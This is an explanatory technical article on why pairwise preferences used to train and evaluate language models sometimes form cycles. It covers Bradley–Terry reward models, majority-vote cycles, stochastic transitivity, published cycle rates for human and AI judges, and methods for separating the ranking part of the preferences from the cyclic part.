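# What causes cycles in pairwise preference data for AI training

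## Pairwise preferences and what a cycle is

Developers train and grade language models using pairwise preferences, in which a person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The methods that use these preferences mostly assume that the responses can be ranked from worst to best. But the preferences sometimes form a cycle, in which a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, so none of the three is best.

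*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the problem of turning paired comparisons into one ranking back at least to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French thinker who studied majority votes. Psychologists and economists later looked for cycles in the choices of individual people. The problem now also arises in training language models, where a model learns from thousands of comparisons.

### Where preference data come from

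*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Human annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response to a prompt a single score. The developer then tunes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

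One of their prompts, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", can serve as an example with three short responses. GPT-3.5 wrote response A for their experiment, but B and C are made up.

- **A:** "No, Oppenheimer did not win the Nobel Prize."
- **B:** "No. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, never won one."
- **C:** "No, though other physicists nominated him for the physics prize."

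An annotator comparing A with B often has more than two options. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that forces a choice because it has no middle. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a narrow win and an easy one were recorded identically. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be right or both wrong.

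The judge can be a person or a language model asked which of two responses is better. Human labels are expensive (Lambert puts the cost of a serious effort at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars), and many new teams use an AI judge instead. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models.

Some ways of building a preference dataset rule out cycles. If a judge rates each response from 1 to 5 and the developer pairs a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one, the pairs follow the order of the ratings. Pairs taken from an annotator's ranking of all three responses also follow a single order. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't show a cycle either, however the judge would have compared a third response. Cycles can appear only where judges compare responses two at a time and some responses appear in more than one comparison.

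Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, using methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with a model trained with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

### Transitivity, triads and cycles

Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Height comparisons are transitive, for example. The smallest set of judgements that can violate transitivity by forming a cycle is a triad, which is three responses to one prompt with all three pairs judged.

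A triad has three pairs, each with two possible winners, so there are eight possible patterns if the judge may not declare a tie. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of how people make decisions, lists the six that are transitive. The other two are cycles, one in each direction.

An annotator could plausibly produce a cycle with the Oppenheimer responses while having a decent reason for each choice. She picks A over B because the question is yes-or-no and A is shorter. She picks B over C because B explains who Oppenheimer was. She picks C over A because A leaves out a nomination, which is relevant to a question about the prize.

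A cycle can include more than three items. But if a judge has compared every pair, without ties, some three of the items in any longer cycle also form a cycle. For example, a judge might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If the judge also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if the judge prefers A to C, then A, C and D do. Checking every group of three is therefore enough to tell whether a fully judged set contains a cycle.

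*TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on inconsistent AI judges, uses a broader definition that includes some ties. If A beats B and B beats C, any result other than a clear win for A over C counts as circular. A tie between A and C breaks transitivity but doesn't complete a cycle, so this definition can give a higher count than one limited to actual preference cycles.

### Why single scores cannot reproduce a cycle

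Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the chosen responses a high probability of beating the rejected ones.

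Suppose the scores had to favour the winner of every pair in the annotator's cycle. Gao and colleagues give the short proof that they can't:

A cycle would require r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), so the third is impossible.

Any method that gives each response a single number and prefers the higher one runs into the same contradiction, whether or not it uses the S-shaped curve. That number may have to reflect many things at once. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's own psychology and culture. Scoring such qualities separately and adding up the scores doesn't help, because the total is still one number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reward systems with several dimensions. DPO has the same problem. It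 has no separate reward model, but it in effect scores a response by how much more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the starting model was.

Bradley–Terry scores set the probability that each item wins a comparison, and each label is a single random draw at that probability. Three labels can therefore form a cycle even though the scores rank the items consistently. The proof rules out only cycles in which every winner was more likely to win than to lose.

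### One judge, many judges, whole models

Researchers use the word "cycle" for loops in quite different bodies of data, and it matters which one they have in mind.

The annotator above was one judge working on one prompt. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) looks for cycles at the same level in AI judges by counting loops of three separately for each document.

Pooling several judges on one prompt can create a cycle that none of them has. Suppose three annotators each have a tidy ranking of the Oppenheimer responses, and the developer takes the majority on each pair:

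| Annotator | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who ranks A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Ben, who ranks B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Cleo, who ranks C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator's preferences are transitive. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation back past Condorcet to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The judges can also be machines, as in *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several AI judges and estimates how reliable each one is.

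A cycle can also form without a vote. Suppose the developer buys one label per pair and happens to send A-or-B to Ana, who picks A, B-or-C to Ben, who picks B, and C-or-A to Cleo, who picks C. The three labels form a cycle. Unless the dataset records who judged each pair, these labels are indistinguishable from those of one person with cyclic preferences.

Combining annotators' votes can also remove a cycle. If one annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, while four others rank the responses A, B, C, the group prefers A to C by four votes to one, so its preferences don't form a cycle.

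Comparisons of whole models add up results over many prompts, and a cycle at one level is not evidence of a cycle at another. Suppose models X, Y and Z wrote responses A, B and C, and the developer counts which model wins more prompts in each pairing. If the judge's rankings on three prompts differ in the way Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's do, the totals can have X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, even though the judge is transitive on each prompt. The judge may also loop on the Oppenheimer prompt but rank the models X, Y, Z on 99 others, in which case X beats Z by 99 prompts to one and the totals contain no cycle.

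Cycles between whole models cause trouble especially for leaderboards. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has an AI judge compare each model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the top-ranked model depends on which one is the reference. With Y as the reference, X ranks first because it beats Y while Z loses to Y. With X as the reference, Z ranks first, and with Z as the reference, Y ranks first. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites earlier research that found AlpacaEval rankings sensitive to the choice of reference for this reason.

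### When the same judge gives different answers

So far each judge has given one answer per pair. In practice, an annotator who sees A and B again next week may switch, and an AI judge may switch between runs. Transitivity then has to be defined in terms of how often a judge prefers one item to the other. Researchers estimate these rates for people from repeated trials, but they can sometimes read them directly from a language model. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) does this by using the probability that the model assigns to each answer before it writes anything.

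The two common versions of stochastic transitivity apply when a judge picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the judge to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the judge to pick A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two rates.

Suppose a judge picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the judge to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter because it fixes the exact rate. The odds multiply, so 7 to 3 times 3 to 2 gives 7 to 2, or about 78%. If the judge picks A over C only 55% of the time, the majority choices still rank A above B above C, but strong transitivity fails. At 45%, weak transitivity fails too,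 and the majority choices form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Song and colleagues note that the weak form holds exactly when each response can be given a single score so that the preferred response in every pair scores higher, whatever the size of the margins. The strong form follows if each response has one fixed score and a noisy judge adds independent random noise of the same kind to both scores in every comparison. Chawla and colleagues use the strong form as a test because a violation too large to be explained by limited data is evidence against every model of this kind, including Bradley–Terry.

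*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* explains that the strong form is equivalent to the condition that if A does at least as well as B against one opponent, A does at least as well as B against any other. Leaderboards that rank models by their results against a single reference rely on this condition.

Even a loop in the rates doesn't prove that the judge ever held circular preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her rankings on the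 three days are the same as Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's.

A second adviser in the story picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He passes the weak test, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices, whereas one could produce those of the adviser whose rates form a cycle. In such a mixture, each of the second adviser's 90% preferences would be absent from 10% of the rankings, so at least 80% of the rankings would contain both. Any transitive ranking that contains both also places the alumni centre above the coffee shop, so he would have to pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

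A cycle in preference data can have several different causes. The annotator may have found the Oppenheimer responses about equally good and guessed. An AI judge may have favoured whichever response came first. The prompt may have left open how much detail the user wanted, or three people with three sensible rankings may each have supplied one label. These causes call for different treatment. Asking again can settle a guess, and swapping the order can reveal that a judge favours the first response, but deleting one of the three people's labels to break the cycle would overrule someone who made no mistake. Developers therefore need to know which causes produced the cycles they find, and which of those cycles training should preserve.

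## How cycles are counted and how common they are

Most preference datasets cannot contain a cycle, regardless of what the human or AI labelers preferred. Where cycles can appear, published rates range from under 1% to 83%, and much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things. Most of these counts use AI judges.

### Which datasets can contain cycles

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, has only two responses per prompt, though more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it. The human labels that come with AlpacaEval have the same limit. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe about 650 questions with four annotators each, but only two responses per question.

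Other datasets have many responses per prompt but derive their pairs from scores that already rank the responses. SHP-2, a Stanford dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange threads, covers about 900,000 prompts and 4.8 million responses. According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), SHP-2 counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. If A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is later and higher-scoring than C, so these preferences cannot form a cycle.

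Jahan and colleagues built a collection of 1.3 million human judgements of long answers from SHP-2 and two other sources. The other two hold only about 53,000 judgements, so at least 95% of the collection comes from SHP-2, which cannot contain cycles.

In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. If a developer pairs higher-scored responses with lower-scored ones, the resulting preferences can't form a cycle. A ranking can also hide a cycle, because an annotator whose choices on separate pairs would have formed one has to settle on a single order.

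Measuring how often people form cycles requires one person to judge every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt. Such data are rare. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has a suitable design. Under its instructions, each annotator works through three files, one for each pairing of three systems, with 150 comparisons in each. If the files cover the same questions, every annotator completes 150 triads. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) partly meets the requirement. Groups of three crowdworkers each judged 30 randomly drawn pairs of models on a single instruction, so some triads are complete and others lack a comparison. How often one person's judgements of model responses form cycles has not yet been established.

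### What random answers would produce

A judge who answered at random would be more likely to produce a cycle when comparing more responses. For a triad, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, or 25%. Four responses have six pairs and therefore 64 patterns. Four things can be ordered in 24 ways, so 24 patterns match a ranking and the other 40 (62.5%) contain a cycle. With seven responses, 99.8% of patterns contain a cycle.

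Even a good judge is more likely to produce a cycle when there are more responses to compare. Suppose the responses have a true order and a judge gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently. A set of three responses then has a 9% chance of containing a cycle, a set of four has a 25% chance, and a set of seven has a 78% chance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, simulated judges of this kind on sets of 8 to 12 responses and found a cycle in about 95% of the sets.

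There is a shortcut for counting the cyclic triads in a larger set. If a judge has compared every pair of n responses without ties, it is enough to know how many comparisons each response won:

cyclic triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all responses, where w is a response's number of wins

The first term is the number of triads. Every transitive triad has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting the transitive triads from the total leaves the number of cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) traces statistical work on departures from transitivity back to a coefficient of consistency that Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940.

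### Triads, with and without ties

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge compare all three pairs of responses from three models to each AlpacaEval prompt. They averaged the probability that the judge gave to each answer over both presentation orders. Their main measure is the percentage of prompts on which the three results violate transitivity. They repeated this for four trios of models, some closely matched and some far apart. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%.

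Most of these violations were not preference cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. With ties allowed, comparing three responses in pairs can produce 27 patterns. Thirteen fit a ranking with ties allowed, and the other 14 count as violations, but only two of those are cycles. The remaining 12 include A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. That result can be reasonable if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice, while the gap between A and C is large enough.

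Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's rate falls to between 0.25% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to between 0.25% and 2.0%. On the most closely matched trio, GPT-4-Turbo's violations drop from 68 of 805 prompts to 23. The difference between the judges also disappears, with both averaging 1.3% over the four trios. Averaging over the two orders had left many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's probabilities near 50%, inside the tie band.

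In the GPT comparison, weaker judges had more transitivity violations that include ties, but not more cycles. This complicates the common claim that weaker judges violate transitivity more. *Can LLMs Rank?* describes earlier work as consistently finding this, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links smaller models, and complex or subjective tasks, with more violations in judgements of search results. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that ties cause 85–90% of transitivity violations, and that more capable judges are not always more consistent.

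*TrustJudge* also mixes the two. Its Non-Transitivity Ratio is the number of sets with a violation divided by the number of possible sets of that size. Violations include the broad class of circular results described earlier, as well as any triad in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie.

### Sets of four, and triads that cannot be tested

Liu and colleagues tested AI judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies one preferred response and three rejected ones for each prompt. Each judge compared all six pairs of responses and could declare a tie, which happened about 8% of the time on average. A prompt counted as cyclic if the wins and losses contained a loop of any length. The share of cyclic prompts was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and reached 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% for random answers without ties.

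A tie cannot be part of a loop under this definition, so ties lower the count, whereas they raised it in the GPT-4-Turbo experiment. A judge that called every pair a tie would have no cycles, so a low cycle rate may mean only that the judge often declined to choose. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four different sets of judging instructions. The set that produced the fewest cycles, on 2.3% of prompts, also had the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, while the set that produced the most, on 6.7%, had the highest, 85.7%. They attribute this to cautious instructions producing more ties, which leaves fewer chances for a loop to form.

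A judge can also score 100% accuracy and still produce a cycle, because the benchmark's labels cover only the three pairs that include the preferred response. This happens if the judge picks that response every time but prefers the three rejected ones in a circle. The win counts are then 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic triad.

Jahan and colleagues looked for cycles of three in AI judgements of long answers. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates are higher than the 1.3% average for the GPT judges, but they may use a different denominator. Jahan and colleagues treat some triads as untestable. For example, if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle.

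Leaving such triads out raises the cycle rate. If a judge's preferences are transitive and the letters are assigned at random, B ranks in the middle only a third of the time, and the first two comparisons leave a cycle possible only in those cases. If the three rates are shares of testable triads, they would be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads. Random answers would produce cycles in 50% of testable triads, compared with 25% of all triads.

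### Responses caught in a loop

The highest figures come from Yu and colleagues, who wanted to filter unreliable labels out of training data. For each AlpacaEval question, they had Qwen2.5-Max compare the responses of seven models in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. If the same response won both times, they drew a one-way link from the loser to the winner. If the verdict changed with the order, they linked the pair in both directions.

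They then looked for groups of three or more responses in which a path of links leads from every response to every other. They left out groups in which every pair had a two-way link, since those are ties. The remaining groups contained 67.96% of the responses, averaged over five sets of questions. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share was 79% to 83%, depending on the set.

These figures can include responses that belong to no preference cycle, so they don't show that two-thirds of the responses belonged to one. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently but can't separate neighbours, so its verdict on each neighbouring pair changes with the order in which the two are shown. Six of the 21 pairs then have two-way links. The one-way links lead up the ranking from the worst response to the best, and the two-way links lead back down. All seven responses therefore fall into one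 group, and the question scores 100% even though it has no preference cycles. The same happens if the only inconsistent pair is the top response and the bottom one.

Comparing more models also raises the figure. If a judge picked at random in each order, more than 99.9% of the responses would be in such a group.

Yu and colleagues also calculated entropy, which measures how disordered the links are. A clean ranking scores 0, and seven responses in one group with equal records score 1. Qwen2.5-Max averaged 0.81. A judge that ties every pair gets the worst possible entropy score, although it would have no violations under the group measure.

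### Comparing the rates

How common cycles appear depends on whether you count triads or documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tested four AI judges and found that 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. The share of documents is higher because a single cycle is enough for a document to be counted. A document with eight summaries, for example, has 56 triads, so one cycle is under 2% of them.

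The cycles were also unevenly spread across documents. For every judge, the median document had no cycles, but on one document 30.4% of Mistral Small's triads were cycles, more than expected from random answers.

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, with tie band | Prompts where three responses violate transitivity | 4.0–8.5% (GPT-4-Turbo), 21–23% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Depends on how often the judge ties |
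| Xu and colleagues, without tie band | Prompts where three responses form a cycle | 0.25–2.9% (GPT-4-Turbo), 0.25–2.0% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | 25% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Triads that form a cycle | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Triads that form a cycle, probably among testable ones | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% | 50% if only testable triads count |
| Liu and colleagues | Sets of four with any cycle | 5.0% (GPT-5.2) to 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 62.5% without ties |
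| Yu and colleagues | Responses in a cyclic group, with two-way links | 67.96% (Qwen2.5-Max) | Over 99.9% |

Most of these results are closer than they look when expressed as shares of triads. A set of four responses has four triads, and without ties at most two of them can be cycles. If 5.0% of sets contain a cycle, then between 1.25% and 2.5% of triads are cyclic, and a rate of 8.2% of sets means between 2% and 4% of triads. Ties make the conversion approximate. With the adjusted figures for long answers, four of the studies put the share of cyclic triads between a fraction of 1% and about 6%. The 68% figure can't be converted, because it doesn't separate cycles from pairs whose winner changed with the order.

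The studies used different judges, prompts and responses, so the table doesn't show which judge is most consistent. Sets of closely matched responses tend to give higher cycle rates, so a researcher can raise or lower the rate by choosing which models to compare.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a loop

Counting cycles ignores the strength of the preferences. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a 49% chance of picking A over C counts as a violation just as a 0% chance does. Xu and colleagues therefore added a measure that takes strength into account. For each pair, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the judge's probability from the other two pairs. They then compared the predicted and actual probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and averaged the result over the three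 pairs.

GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on the four trios, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 on each. So GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences deviated about twice as much from the Bradley–Terry predictions, although the two judges produced cycles equally often on average.

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied the Hodge decomposition to rankings. The decomposition divides the preferences into a part that follows from giving each response a score and a part that consists of cycles.

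The method can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one response's chance of winning to its chance of losing. A negative value means the response usually loses. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

Suppose an AI judge has log-odds of 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and −0.4 for A over C. Its preferences form a cycle because it picks A over B and B over C about 73% of the time each, but C over A about 60% of the time.

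The decomposition chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the three log-odds, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. When every pair has equal weight, each response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses:

- **A:** (1.0 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.2
- **B:** (−1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0
- **C:** (−1.0 + 0.4) / 3 = −0.2

The differences between these scores are the ranking part. Subtracting them from the original log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

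| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A over C | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Sum of squares | 2.16 | 0.24 | 1.92 |

The cyclic part favors A over B, B over C, and C over A by 0.8 each. Because the two parts are orthogonal, their sums of squares add up to the total. The cyclic part accounts for 1.92 of that 2.16, or 89%. The best scores put A above C, although the judge usually prefers C.

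Preference data can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. If the log-odds for A over C were 0.4 instead of −0.4, the judge would prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so there would be no cycle. But Bradley–Terry would predict 2.0 for A over C from the other two log-odds, and because of the shortfall, the cyclic part would still be about 40% of the total.

Singh and Davidov start with a ranking in which A leads B by a, B leads C by a and A leads C by 2a, then add a loop of strength b that favors A over B, B over C and C over A. The log-odds become a + b, a + b and 2a − b. Any loop breaks the Bradley–Terry pattern. Strong stochastic transitivity fails once b exceeds a/2, where the cyclic part is about 11% of the total. A preference cycle appears only once b exceeds 2a, where the cyclic part is about 67%. Chawla and colleagues tested whether AI judges satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

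The split also needs data finer than a single win or loss. If a researcher records each win as 1 and each loss as −1, a transitive triad has a cyclic part of 11%, because A beats C by the same amount as A beats B. The method suits repeated judgements, ratings of how much better one response is, or probabilities read from a language model. Wins that never vary can't be converted to log-odds either, because a 100% chance of winning has infinite log-odds.

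For larger sets, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part into cycles within triads and longer cycles that contain no fully judged triad, such as a loop through A, B, C and D when nobody has compared A with C or B with D. They suggest that if most of the cyclic part is in triads, the order of close neighbours may be unreliable while the broad ranking holds. For example, the items ranked 27, 28 and 29 might be in the wrong order, but those ranked 4, 60 and 100 probably aren't.

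They call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A large leftover means that no set of scores describes the data well, but it does not identify the cause. They point out that cyclic preferences may be a real feature of the data rather than an error.

### Testing whether one score per response fits

Even a judge whose preferences fit a set of scores perfectly will produce some cyclic part by chance, because any finite sample of judgements is noisy. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives a way to test whether the cyclic part is larger than noise would explain.

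Their test is for numerical judgements, such as a rating from −3 for "B is much better" to 3 for "A is much better". They also discuss how to extend it to plain wins and losses. The researcher averages the ratings for each pair, finds the best-fitting scores and computes

R = the sum over pairs of n × (average rating − difference in scores)²

where n is the number of ratings for that pair. R is the squared cyclic part, weighted by the amount of data. The researcher then works out how large R would usually be if the scores fitted and only noise separated them from the averages. If the observed R exceeds 95% of those values, the test rejects the scores at the usual 5% level.

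Suppose the three numbers in the triad above are average ratings, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. With five ratings per pair, R is 5 × 1.92 = 9.6. Dividing by the variance, 4, gives 2.4, which is below the threshold of 3.84 for a triad. Ten ratings per pair give 4.8, which is above it. The averages form a cycle in both cases, but five ratings per pair are too few to tell this strong cyclic part from noise.

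If the average for A over C is changed to 0.4, there is no cycle. With 20 ratings per pair, the result is about 4.3 and the test still rejects. The rejection is correct, because the differences between three scores can't reproduce the averages, but all three averages agree with the ranking A, B, C. Part of the confusion comes from Singh and Davidov calling a triad "cyclical" whenever its three differences fail to add up, whether or not the preferences form a loop.

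The test can't detect misfit in data that have no loops of comparisons. If a dataset compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, some set of scores will always match the two averages exactly, so R is zero. The same is true of the datasets with one pair per prompt. In simulations of data with loops, the test detected misfit much better than the older Kendall–Smith approach. It also found lasting cyclic structure in the results of American professional basketball games.

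Preferences can fail to fit Bradley–Terry without containing a cycle. A judge might pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts almost 99% for the last pair. The judge still ranks A first, B second and C third, but its preferences level off sooner than the logistic curve allows.

Win rates for whole models can also depart from the Bradley–Terry formula without forming a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. The overall win rates of the 20 models in that experiment, averaged over both presentation orders, contained no cycles.

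## Random error, near-ties and presentation order

A judge with a clear ranking in mind can still produce a cycle by getting one comparison wrong. Such mistakes are more likely when two responses are close in quality. Many AI judges also change their verdict when the same two responses swap places.

### How mistakes turn a ranking into a cycle

Suppose the true order of three responses is A, B, C, and a judge gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Most single mistakes do not make a cycle. If the judge wrongly prefers B to A and gets the rest right, the ranking is B, A, C, which is wrong but transitive. A single mistake between B and C gives A, C, B, which is also transitive.

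A lone mistake between A and C does make a cycle, because the judge then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The chance of this is e(1 − e)². The cycle in the other direction needs mistakes on both neighbouring pairs and a correct answer on A and C, which has a chance of e²(1 − e). Adding the two gives

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The rate is 4.75% when e is 0.05, 9% when e is 0.1 and 25% when e is 0.5, where the judge is guessing.

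This model treats the judge as equally likely to confuse the best response with the worst as to confuse two neighbours, which is rarely realistic. In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap widens. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 9 to 4, so A beats C 69% of the time. The chances of the two cycles are then

- **A beats B, B beats C, C beats A:** 0.6 × 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.111
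- **B beats A, C beats B, A beats C:** 0.4 × 0.4 × 9/13 = 0.111

About 22% of triads are cyclic, nearly as many as from guessing. The rate falls quickly once the responses are further apart.

| Each response beats the next | A beats C | Triads with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2% |

In the last row the judge errs on 10% of neighbouring pairs. At that error rate the uniform model produced cycles in 9% of triples, but cycles are rarer here because the judge almost never ranks A and C in the wrong order.

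The two directions came out equally likely in the 60% example, and under Bradley–Terry they always do. The chance of one cycle divided by the chance of the other is the product of the odds around the loop:

exp[(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A))] = exp(0) = 1

If a judge compares the same three responses many times and cycles in one direction appear clearly more often than cycles in the other, Bradley–Terry scores don't describe that judge. The judge may still have a ranking, though. In the uniform model with e at 0.1, the judge has a perfect ranking and still produces one cycle nine times as often as the other. The check works only on repeats of a single triad, because opposite imbalances on two prompts can cancel when a researcher pools the results.

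### Close calls between models

Xu and colleagues chose four trios of models with different gaps in quality, measured by each model's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The rates below are for actual cycles, with no band for ties.

| Trio, with leaderboard win rates | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 0.25% | 1.12% |
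| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 1.24% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 2.86% | 1.99% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, the closest trio had cycles on 23 prompts and the most spread-out trio on 2, though both counts are small. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all 6,840 ordered trios from 20 models, with violations peaking where both gaps were near zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates show no such trend.

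Even 2.86% is far below the 22% to 25% that near-ties would produce in the calculation above. Two models with similar win rates can still write very different responses to a given prompt, so similar win rates only roughly indicate how close two responses are. Each preference in this experiment was also an average of four probability readings, which removes much of the noise in a single answer.

Human judgements are also less consistent on close pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses with direct comparisons of the same responses. For human annotators, the two methods gave the same result on only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches were a tie under one method and a winner under the other, but the methods gave opposite winners on 14.2% of comparisons. The mismatched pairs were closer in perceived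 quality than the matching ones, and annotators disagreed with each other more about them.

### Asking the same judge again

The most direct way to measure random error is to repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal details, had ten annotators judge 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where the annotator had originally called one response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where the original answer was "slightly better".

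These numbers are small, and some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. But the numbers come from pairs the researchers had selected for their substantial differences.

Under the uniform error model, two attempts at the same comparison disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). That is twice the probability of a cycle, so a judge's cycle rate should be half the rate at which the judge disagrees with itself. Agreement of 68% means 32% disagreement and an error rate of 20%, so annotators like these should produce cycles in about 16% of triads, or fewer if their mistakes fall mostly between neighbouring items. The study collected pairs rather than triads, so its data can't be used to test this prediction.

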